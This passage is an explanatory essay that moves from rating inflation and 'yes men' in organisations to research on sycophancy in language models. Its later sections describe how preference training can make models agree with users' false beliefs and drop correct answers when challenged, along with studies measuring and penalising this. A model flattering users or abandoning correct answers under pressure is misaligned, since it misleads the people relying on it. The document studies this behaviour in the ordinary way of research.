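Over 70% of the managers had given a higher official rating than their private one on at least one quality, such as job knowledge or dependability. Many admitted in the interview that they distorted ratings when they thought they had a good reason. Yet nearly 70% had left the overall grade unchanged. Padgett suggests a practical reason. Managers had to attach a written explanation to an overall grade of "outstanding" but not to the same grade for a single quality, so they apparently inflated ratings where it took less effort.

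The 70% figure needs some care, because anyone who fills in the same form twice, weeks or months apart, will change a few answers for no particular reason. Such inconsistency alone would have produced about as many upward differences as downward ones. Padgett found that 65% were upward and 35% downward, which points to real inflation, but random changes could still account for perhaps 70 of every 100 differences, half of them up and half down. Padgett also told managers, before they gave the private rating, that some people consider things other than performance when they grade for the organisation. That may have helped them to be frank, but it may also have led them to think the two ratings ought to differ.

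Managers' answers to a questionnaire suggested why they inflated grades. Those who felt less free to be honest inflated more, and they felt less free when they couldn't back up a grade with specific examples or when employees tended to compare grades. Managers who expected the employee to react badly also inflated more. Padgett had predicted that fear of a bad reaction would lead to inflation only by making managers feel less free to be honest. The direct link between expecting a bad reaction and inflating was added after Padgett looked at the data, so it needs to be confirmed in another sample. It is consistent with the experiments, in which raters were lenient where a bad reaction was most likely.

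### When a grade decides someone's pay

Ratings at that university had little effect on pay because union contracts set most employees' raises. In *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) studied ratings that determined someone's pay, given by raters who never had to face the person they rated.

In the experiment, 780 people were paid to type out text from hard-to-read images online. Each worker saw ten timed pages of ten images, and the average worker got about 42 of the 100 right. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw one worker's score on one or four randomly chosen pages and estimated the percentage that worker got right across all ten. Supervisors also saw how the whole group of workers had done. All participants were anonymous.

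For some pairs, the worker earned a bonus of two cents for every point of the rating, up to $2, which the researchers paid. Some supervisors got a flat $4 for their part, and others lost money if their estimate was wrong. These are the averages for supervisors who saw a single page:

| Worker's bonus depends on rating | Supervisor's pay depends on accuracy | True performance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
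| No | No | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| No | Yes | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Yes | No | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 42.4 | 46.7 |

With no bonus at stake, supervisors' ratings were roughly accurate on average, so the thought of a stranger reading a low score wasn't enough to make them generous. When the rating determined a bonus, they rated too high by nearly nine points, even though they gained nothing from it themselves.

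Paying supervisors for accuracy roughly halved the overshoot. After adjusting for the scores that supervisors happened to see, Kusterer and Sliwka estimate that accuracy pay removed about two thirds of the leniency caused by the bonus. The penalty for small errors was tiny. A supervisor whose rating was ten points too high lost four cents, while the worker gained 20 cents.

Kusterer and Sliwka work with a model by the economists Prendergast and Topel, in which the supervisor weighs the worker's gain against the discomfort or cost of being wrong. The gain rises steadily with the rating, but the cost rises with the square of the error, so the first few points of generosity cost almost nothing. The supervisor stops where one more point would cost as much as it is worth:

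rating = E + c × (B + b) / (a + p)

Here E is the supervisor's best estimate of the true performance, and the rest is inflation. Inflation grows with c, how much the supervisor cares about the worker; B, the bonus per point; and b, the pleasure a worker takes in a higher grade. It shrinks with a, the supervisor's own wish to be accurate, and p, the pay for accuracy. Doubling the sum of a and p halves the inflation.

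The fraction doesn't depend on how good the work was, so the model predicts the same number of extra points for strong and weak workers. The ratings fit that prediction. The bonus raised ratings both for workers whose page looked good and for those whose page looked bad, with no detectable difference between the two groups, although the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a modest one.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which raters were more lenient only toward poor work. The results suggest that the two kinds of leniency have different causes.

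A supervisor can use a bonus to do a favour for a strong worker or a weak one, since it is worth as much to either. But a supervisor has to worry about an unpleasant meeting only when there is bad news to report.

In the model, c fared worst. Kusterer and Sliwka measured how willing each supervisor was to share money with a worker, and found that the more generous supervisors rated more accurately. They had expected these supervisors to inflate the most, especially when a bonus was at stake. The generous supervisors also spent longer on the rating, 110 seconds against 86 for the more self-interested. Supervisors on a flat fee lost no money by inflating, so a high grade may have been the easy option for those who didn't want to study the figures.

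More information about the worker also did little to make supervisors less generous. Those who saw four pages followed the evidence more closely than those who saw one, but when a bonus was at stake and they weren't paid for accuracy, they still gave an average rating of 50.4.

### When the person graded scores the grader

The supervisors in that experiment were lenient without any reaction from the worker to worry about, but the workers did get a chance to react later. Kusterer and Sliwka showed them their ratings alongside their true performance and let them divide money between themselves and the supervisor who had rated them. This is close to a user's vote on a review, except that the workers knew exactly how accurate the rating was.

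Workers rated above their true performance gave up an average of 33 cents to raise the supervisor's pay by 59 cents, while those rated below it gave up 23 cents to raise it by 42 cents. The pattern held even when the rating had no effect on the worker's own pay, so workers weren't just sharing the extra money a high rating had earned them.

Workers kept giving supervisors more as ratings rose above the correct number. If they had been rewarding accuracy, they would have given the most to supervisors who got the number right and less to those who erred in either direction. Chance determined which supervisor rated which worker, and on which pages, so the result can't merely reflect better workers being more generous.

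Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell a reward for a favourable verdict from a reward for good work. For example, university students with high marks who give their teachers high ratings may be returning a favour, but a good teacher also produces students who deserve high marks. To separate the two, a researcher needs a measure of learning other than the teacher's own marks, such as the students' results in a later course taught by someone else.

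Peer review is easier to study, because several reviewers judge the same paper and people other than its authors can judge the reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected such judgments at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors, other reviewers, the senior "meta-reviewers" who oversee reviewers, and experts who had not handled the paper all scored reviews from 1 to 7, with authors scoring the reviews of their own papers.

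Authors gave higher scores to reviews that liked their papers. Earlier studies had found this too, but it proves little without more information, since the favourable reviews might really have been better. Goldberg and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of reviews that met three conditions:

- the same author had scored both, for the same paper, and one recommended acceptance while the other recommended rejection
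- the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter
- at least two non-authors had scored each review, and their average scores for the two were within one point of each other.

The first condition rules out the possibility that people who write better papers are easier to please. The third separates a review's verdict from its quality, because people with no stake in the paper considered the two reviews about equally good.

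In the 418 pairs that qualified, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. With ties broken at random, the favourable review scored higher in 82% of pairs. Authors also rated the unfavourable reviews lower on understanding of the paper, coverage, support for claims and constructive advice, so splitting the score into separate criteria did not stop the verdict from affecting it.

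The authors had nothing to gain from this, since their scores did not affect whether the conference accepted the paper and had no consequences for the reviewer.

Authors must sometimes be right to rate an unfavourable review lower, because it contains mistakes that only someone who knew the work intimately could see. But this would have to happen very often to produce a gap this large, and the non-authors, who had the paper as well as the review, showed no strong preference for favourable reviews.

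The non-authors' scores are an imperfect measure of quality. In a separate trial, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repeated headings, copied abstracts and other useless text, raising their average length from 268 words to 755. Outside experts who saw the padded versions gave them 4.29 on average, against 3.73 for the originals, which is a good reason to have matched the reviews on length. Goldberg and colleagues also cite a medical-journal study with a firmer standard, in which researchers planted known flaws in a fictitious manuscript. Editors' scores for the reviews rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers caught.

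The NeurIPS reviewers had no reward that depended on the authors' scores, so the study can't show whether they would have softened their verdicts to earn higher scores. Journals and conferences that honour good reviewers generally have editors or meta-reviewers choose them. If they used authors' scores instead, a reviewer who wanted the honour would, on these figures, do better to recommend acceptance than to pad the review.

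## Why a judge with an opinion rewards guessing that opinion

NeurIPS authors preferred favorable reviews of their papers. But even a judge who only wants an accurate evaluation can reward agreement, because their own opinion may be all they have to check it against. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyzes how this affects firms that pay workers according to a boss's subjective assessment.

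### The model of yes men

The economist Robin Hanson gives a compact version of the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to know a number, X, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can study the problem and produce an estimate, S, which gets more accurate the harder the worker tries. The boss also has an estimate, B, which is less accurate than S could be. If nobody will ever learn anything more about X, the boss can only judge S by comparing it with B, so the boss pays the worker more the closer the two are.

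This works well enough as long as the worker knows nothing about B. Both estimates depend on X, so a worker who studies X more carefully will usually get closer to the boss's estimate. But if the worker can also find out what the boss thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, an hour spent on that may bring S closer to B than another hour spent on X. That doesn't help the boss, who already knows B.

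In Prendergast's model, the worker wants to conform only because the firm uses incentive pay to get them to work hard. A worker on a flat salary has no reason to shade the estimate or to improve it. The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty, and Prendergast shows that it may do best to give up incentive pay altogether. This result doesn't depend on workers' dislike of risk, which economists often use to explain weak incentive pay. Prendergast also expects yes men to make firms more centralised, presumably because bosses have less to gain from asking subordinates.

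The same problem arises when a firm checks the grades its supervisors give. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in an early version of *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors directly can turn them into yes men, and suggest that firms make pay depend less on performance instead. But Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, study employees who compete for a prize and find that the threat of yes-man behaviour can push the strength of incentives either to zero or above the efficient level, so weaker incentives aren't always the answer.

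### A worked example

Suppose the quality of business plans averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of plans fall between 40 and 60. A reviewer studies one plan and gets a reading of 40, and such readings have errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. A low reading is partly bad luck, so the best estimate lies between the reading and the average, and here it is exactly halfway:

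honest estimate = 50 + [10² / (10² + 10²)] × (40 − 50) = 45

Suppose the plan's author is now the judge, authors overrate their own plans by 15 points on average, and the reviewer earns more the closer the report comes to the author's self-rating. A reviewer who can't see the self-rating does best by adding 15 to their own estimate of 45 and reporting 60. This is *recoverable inflation*. The report is too high, but it still rises and falls with what the reviewer found, so a reader who knows about the 15 points can subtract them and get back to 45.

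If the author has written "I'd give this a 70" at the top of the plan, the reviewer reports 70, whether their own score was 20 or 90. This is *uninformative conformity*. No correction can recover the reviewer's own score, because it had no effect on the report.

Often the reviewer will have only a clue to the author's self-rating, such as the author's tone. Suppose that self-ratings average 15 above the plan's quality, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a guess based on tone misses the self-rating by a similar amount. The last two columns of the table show the average squared gap between the reviewer's report and the self-rating, which the reviewer wants to keep small.

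| What the reviewer knows about the self-rating | Report after a reading of 40 | Rise in the report if the reading were 10 points higher | Squared gap without studying the plan | Squared gap after studying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 5 | 200 | 150 |
| A clue pointing to 70 | 66 | 2 | 67 | 60 |
| The self-rating, 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a clue, the reviewer still uses the reading a little, but someone who sees the report can no longer work out what the reading was. A reading of 40 with a clue pointing to 70 produces a report of 66, and so does a reading of 55 with a clue pointing to 65, even though the first plan looked worse than average and the second looked better.

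The clue also gives the reviewer less reason to study the plan. Studying it reduces the squared gap by 50 when the reviewer knows nothing about the self-rating, and by about 7 when there is a clue. It doesn't reduce the gap at all when the reviewer has seen the self-rating of 70, so that reviewer has no financial reason to open the plan.

Seeing the author's opinion would do no harm if the reviewer gained nothing by matching it. An honest reviewer would subtract the usual 15 points from the 70 and treat the resulting 55 as a second reading. Averaging it with the first reading of 40 and the overall average of 50 gives about 48. An investor who had only the author's self-rating would estimate 52.5. The honest review would lower that estimate by about four points, while the conforming review would leave it unchanged.

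### When a reader can undo the inflation

In the published version of *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996), a firm penalises a supervisor whose grade differs from management's private reading of the worker, so the supervisor "will try to guess what management knows". Guessing does little damage by itself. Management's reading is unbiased and the supervisor can't see it, so the best guess at the reading is also the best guess at the worker's true performance. Grades do bunch toward the average, just as the reading of 40 became an estimate of 45.

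Prendergast and Topel then consider supervisors who like some workers more than others. In their model, favouritism of a known average size has no effect on pay or incentives, since the firm can allow for it. Unpredictable favouritism does affect them, and where it is harmful the firm relies less on supervisors' opinions and more on measures that supervisors can't distort, such as seniority.

The plan reviews would have the same weakness if authors differed in how much they overrated themselves. Suppose some overrate themselves by 5 points and others by 25, and the reviewer can tell which kind an author is but a later reader can't. A report of 60 could then correspond to an honest estimate of 55 or 35.

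Prendergast and Topel add in a note that known favouritism is harmless only if supervisors grade on a continuous scale. It is much harder to undo when they can only choose between "good" and "bad". If the reviewer who can't see the self-rating had to call each plan above or below average, and tried to guess the author's own answer, they would say "above average" for any reading over 20. About 98% of plans would get that verdict, so knowing about the 15 points would hardly help a reader tell them apart.

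Some evidence suggests that people allow for an AI's bias. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing savings and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

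The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such a chatbot to push those choices apart. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some sycophancy and discount for it, so that only sycophancy beyond what they expect misleads them. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (0.26 standard deviations against 0.10), which is consistent with the model. But the more sycophantic chatbot also gave people a more one-sided set of arguments, and that alone could have weakened the effect even if nobody discounted for sycophancy.

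### Paying for both effort and honesty

In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the firm can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker with a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. The firm then does as well as if it could observe everything itself.

A simple scheme shows how this is possible. The firm asks the reviewer for two numbers, the reading and the clue about the judge's opinion, and a formula agreed in advance combines them into a prediction of that opinion. For example, a reading of 40 and a clue of 70 give a prediction of 66. The closer the prediction is to the judge's actual opinion, the more the reviewer is paid. Lying about either number can't improve the prediction, because the formula already makes the best possible guess from the true numbers. Some lies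 would pay equally well, so the scheme relies on reviewers telling the truth when lying wouldn't pay more. Studying the plan still makes the prediction slightly more accurate, and the firm can increase the pay for accuracy until studying is worth the reviewer's time.

The scheme has three requirements. To write the formula, the firm must know how opinions, readings and true quality are related. The judge must state their opinion honestly, even if a false one would save money. And the reading must still help predict the judge's opinion after the reviewer has used every other clue. If the reviewer has already seen the self-rating, this third requirement isn't met, however much the firm pays.

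Peer prediction, a related method with similar requirements, compares a reviewer's report with another reviewer's instead of with the boss's opinion. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) sets out the payment rule. A formula turns one reviewer's report into a probability that a randomly chosen peer will report, say, "good". The reviewer's pay depends on how accurate that probability is, so the reviewer does best by reporting honestly if the peer does too.

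*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that the method requires reviewers to start from shared beliefs and each reviewer's private observation to be related to the peer's. One attempt at such a scheme for honest grading failed because it scored graders against a quantity unrelated to what they had seen. Even a sound design allows outcomes in which nobody conveys any information. For example, two reviewers who call every plan "good" will predict each other perfectly.

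### Why bosses advertise their opinions

Hanson objects that the model doesn't describe real yes men. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide B until the last possible moment and try to stop employees from comparing notes. In Hanson's experience, bosses with yes men instead make their views clear and encourage subordinates to talk to one another.

Hanson suggests two explanations. Bosses may want to show dominance, or they may have bosses of their own who would think less of a manager whose subordinates disagreed with them. Such a manager has good reason to let the team know what to say while appearing to welcome dissent. Hanson offers no data for either, and one reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked.

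A manager may also share an opinion for a more innocent reason, to save the worker time. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a worker who benefits only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, so the worker gains nothing just by agreeing. Telling the worker what the manager knows prevents duplicated effort, but it also makes the worker's own research matter less. If the manager's knowledge would save the worker little effort, the manager may do better to keep quiet. But a worker who suspects that the manager is hiding something will slack off, even when the manager knows nothing.

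Hanson's objection weakens the model's explanation of bosses' behavior, but not its prediction about workers. If bosses announce their views and still reward agreement, workers are in the last row of the table. Authors who say how proud they are of a plan are often in the same position as those bosses, though they have probably never thought about how the remark affects the reviewer's incentives.

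### When the judge has a stake as well as an opinion

The boss in Prendergast's model loses money when the estimate of X is wrong, so the boss has a reason to look for a remedy, such as hiding B, weakening incentives or writing a better contract. An author who judges a review of their own plan may not want a remedy, because even if they want to know what is wrong with the plan, they may also want to hear that it is good or need a high score to show an investor.

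A stake can make it pay to go beyond the judge's opinion. Suppose the author's reward to the reviewer falls with the squared gap between report and self-rating, but also rises by k for every extra point of praise:

reward = −(report − self-rating)² + k × report

The best report is then the self-rating plus k/2. With k = 10, a reviewer who can see the self-rating of 70 reports 75, and one who can't see it reports 65 instead of 60. The workers in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment behaved as if k were positive, giving supervisors more money for more inflated ratings. When the worker controls the reward, even a supervisor who isn't fond of the worker has a reason to inflate the rating.

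The stake also undermines the contracts meant to restore honesty, because they depend on the judge stating their opinion truthfully. An author who wants a higher score can claim to think the plan deserves a 90.

Inflated ratings are also harder to correct here. To recover the reviewer's honest estimate, a reader would have to know that authors overrate themselves by 15 points and subtract that from the report. An author who believed this about their own plan would already have lowered the self-rating. An author who privately thinks the plan is worth 70 will see a report of 60 as mild criticism, even though the reviewer's honest estimate was 45, which is below average.

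Authors can even encourage agreement without rewarding it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. A more reliable adviser gives its own evidence more weight and so moves further from what the user expected. For example, a reviewer whose errors had a standard deviation of 5 would turn the reading of 40 into an estimate of 42 instead of 45. To pass for a better adviser, a less reliable one should therefore exaggerate how far its estimate is from what the user expected, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this holds if users check every answer equally often.

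The result changes if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose a less reliable adviser, so it becomes worthwhile to keep some answers close to what the user already believes. An author who goes through a harsh review line by line but accepts a kind one at a glance creates this incentive, even if they never give a thumbs-up for praise. The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that the company chooses the AI's answers to protect its reputation and that users know how it chooses them.

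## How approval becomes behaviour in a trained model

A worker in Prendergast's model deliberately agrees with the boss, but preference training can give a language model the same habit without the model intending it. Shapira and colleagues trace this process in two steps, first from the judges' choices to the reward model, and then from the reward model to the trained model's replies. They compare the trained model with the starting model, which is the version just before preference training.

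### What preference training maximises

The usual goal of preference training has two parts:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. When β, the strength of the training, is small, even a slight change incurs a large penalty, so the model stays close to where it started.

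Suppose a user writes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, which is false. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. If the trained model agrees with probability q, the goal becomes:

q − (1/β) × [q ln(q/0.3) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.7)]

Each small increase in q earns the same reward, but it costs more the further q has already risen above 0.3. The best q is the point at which the next increase would cost as much as it earns:

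q / (1 − q) = (0.3 / 0.7) × e^β

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. The probability of agreement becomes about 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2, as in the flattering review of the meal-kit plan. When there are many possible replies, the solution is the reweighting rule from that example.

Shapira and colleagues use this solution to prove when agreement will rise. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let w stand for the weight e^(β × reward). Then, taking both quantities over the starting model's replies:

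change in agreement = Cov(A, w) / average of w

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the replies that agree tend to carry more weight. If the starting model agrees with probability p, it works out as:

Cov(A, w) = p × (1 − p) × (average w when agreeing − average w when correcting)

In the muscle example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing by the average weight of 1.52 gives a rise of 24 percentage points.

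The factor p × (1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1, because a model that almost never agrees with a claim has few agreeing replies to reinforce, and one that nearly always agrees can't agree much more often. In the table, the reward for agreement is fixed at one unit and the starting value of p varies.

| Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
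| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears where the starting model is confident about the facts. The last column shows that this holds only when training is fairly gentle. At β = 5, a reply that the starting model gave once in 100 attempts becomes the usual reply.

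Under strong training, average reward is a poor guide to which behaviour will become more common, because the exponential gives so much weight to replies with very high scores. Suppose every agreeing reply still scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.25, and at β = 0.25 its share of replies rises from 30% to 33%. At β = 1 its share falls to 12%, because the few excellent corrections now have most of the weight. A few flattering replies with very high scores could instead make agreement more common.

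### How judges' choices produce the reward

The extra unit of reward has to come from somewhere, and in preference training it comes from choices between pairs of replies. The pairs that matter are those in which one reply agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that a judge picks the agreeing reply, Shapira and colleagues measure the judges' bias as:

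B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

If judges pick the agreeing reply 73% of the time in every such pair, B is 1. So a preference of a little under three to one is enough to produce the whole shift in the muscle example.

When the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the judges' choices, B equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting replies. When it can't, a positive B guarantees a positive gap only if B is large compared with the reward model's errors.

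A simple count of wins can suggest the wrong sign for B. Suppose judges pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. The agreeing reply wins 54% of the time overall, yet B is slightly negative, at about −0.09, because the formula gives the agreeing reply a very low score in the tenth pair to match its 1% win rate.

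Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour agreement. Agreement may seem kinder, even to a judge who knows the claim is false. Or the judge may hold the same false belief and mistake agreement for accuracy, like a boss who has only their own estimate to check a worker's against.

If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person usually believes what they wrote. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent judges do. They haven't tested this conjecture, although it is the part of their theory most relevant to users who vote on reviews of their own work.

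### A penalty for agreement

The theory also shows how large a penalty would be needed to stop the amplification. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts λ from the reward of any reply that agrees, where:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average w when agreeing / average w when correcting)

If this is negative, λ is zero. In the muscle example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the bonus, so agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the model trained with the penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty should therefore preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned, but it doesn't reduce the original 30%.

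Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they propose a single value that prevents a rise on average. The developer still needs a reliable way to detect agreement, even when a reply conveys it only through emphasis or framing. Training against an imperfect detector will tend to favour the kinds of agreement the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. To penalise praise for a weak business plan, someone would first have to establish that the plan is weak, and anyone who had done that could judge the review themselves.

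Shapira and colleagues haven't tried their penalty in training, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and lowered the reward accordingly. Several open models became less sycophantic. It is not yet known whether Shapira and colleagues' more exact penalty would do less damage to other abilities.

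### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with known answers. They added a user's mistaken guess to some questions, and in others had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models.

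Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Training would therefore reinforce a mistake on many prompts, although correction scored higher on most of them. Some of the gap may be due to style, because a model told to support the user may also write in a warmer or more confident tone.

They then had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies. In a separate comparison of two released models, the one with preference training was more sycophantic than the version without it.

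Training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic overall. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But when they optimised replies against the preference model behind the chatbot Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this was because agreement was only one of several qualities the preference model rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found pressure toward agreement in only parts of the preference data they studied.

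### Following three open models through training

None of this reveals how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from preference training. For that, researchers need copies of the same model from different points in its training, known as checkpoints. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each main stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three tests on each:

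- *SycEval* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues for a wrong one.
- The *Perez* test, named after its lead author, measures how often a model takes the user's side on questions of opinion.
- *ELEPHANT* covers personal advice, and measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful assumption.

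The table gives the scores as percentages, where higher means more sycophantic. The base model has had only pre-training.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
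| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

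The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training on the Perez test, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%. If we count only the points above 50%, Tülu 3 already had about 83% as much sycophancy after fine-tuning as it had after preference training.

The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. ELEPHANT includes posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and Yang and colleagues used 2,000 in which forum users had judged that the writer did. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated these writers from 74% to 88%, compared with 7% of human replies, but OLMo 3 also became less likely to accept the writer's framing of events. These replies evaluate the conduct of the person who reads them, so they are closer to a review of the user's work than quiz answers are.

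After fine-tuning, models scored much higher than their base models on ELEPHANT but lower on SycEval, so fine-tuning isn't a single source of sycophancy either. OLMo 3's largest rise on the Perez test after the base stage, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage built around machine-verifiable rewards, which makes it hard to explain by people's preference for agreement.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. This is weaker evidence than the checkpoints, because one preference pair may change a model more or less than one example to imitate. Preferred replies scored higher than rejected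 ones in all three model families, which is consistent with preference data pushing models toward agreement.

### A rise that nobody voted for

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged it with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues' rebuttals argued for a particular wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and OLMo 3 already gave way to about 60% of them after fine-tuning.

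However, the increase doesn't seem to come from judges favouring agreement. For about half of the preference data, OLMo 3's developers had a large and a small model answer the same prompts, and always labelled the large model's reply as better. An AI judge chose the preferred reply for most of the rest. Across the whole dataset, 5.9% of the preferred replies agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

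The large model, however, was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way when challenged. Training OLMo 3 on the two models' replies alone, with the large model's labelled as better, produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had apparently picked up the large model's habit from many small differences between the replies, each of which looked harmless by itself.

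Shapira and colleagues' formula may still describe the last step, since training that makes a model more likely to give way acts like a reward for giving way. But they trace that reward to a judge's preference for agreement, which doesn't fit this case. So a rise in sycophancy during preference training doesn't by itself show that anyone approved of it.

### How far a claim moves a model, and how firmly it held its answer

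Most of these tests count changed answers, and that count mixes two things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate them by reading the probabilities a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

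The model can switch to the answer a user suggests only if the user's push toward it is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers, with both measured in natural log-odds. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 88% and a wrong answer, B, 12%, a gap of about 2. If the user's "I think the answer is B" has a push of 3, the model switches. If further training raises the gap to 6 and the push to 5, the model keeps its answer. Anyone counting changed answers would conclude that it had become less sycophantic, even though the user's opinion now influences it more.

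Yao and colleagues found something like this in 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models. Later training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the closest alternative two to 20 times larger. As a result, many models changed their answers less often, even though the user's claim carried no less weight.

Base models already moved toward a claim in the prompt, and did so more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons for each released model on four sets of questions, and the base model showed the same ordering in 196 of 200 cases. Not all of this movement is deference, since a sentence that merely mentioned an option had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement of it.

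The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally confident in them. The tendency was already present after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

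Suggesting a specific wrong answer was even more effective. Trained models adopted it on 61–100% of questions when the user suggested it after they had answered, but on only 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Being sure of the answer did little to prevent this in most of the models. If reviews work the same way, an author who objects to a harsh verdict may have more influence than one who says beforehand that the plan is good. This is only a guess, because a review is very different from a one-letter answer.

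Yang and colleagues' base models yielded to rebuttals far more easily on SycEval. That test measured a mixture of the two behaviours because half of its rebuttals came before the question. Most of the rebuttals also included more than a simple objection.

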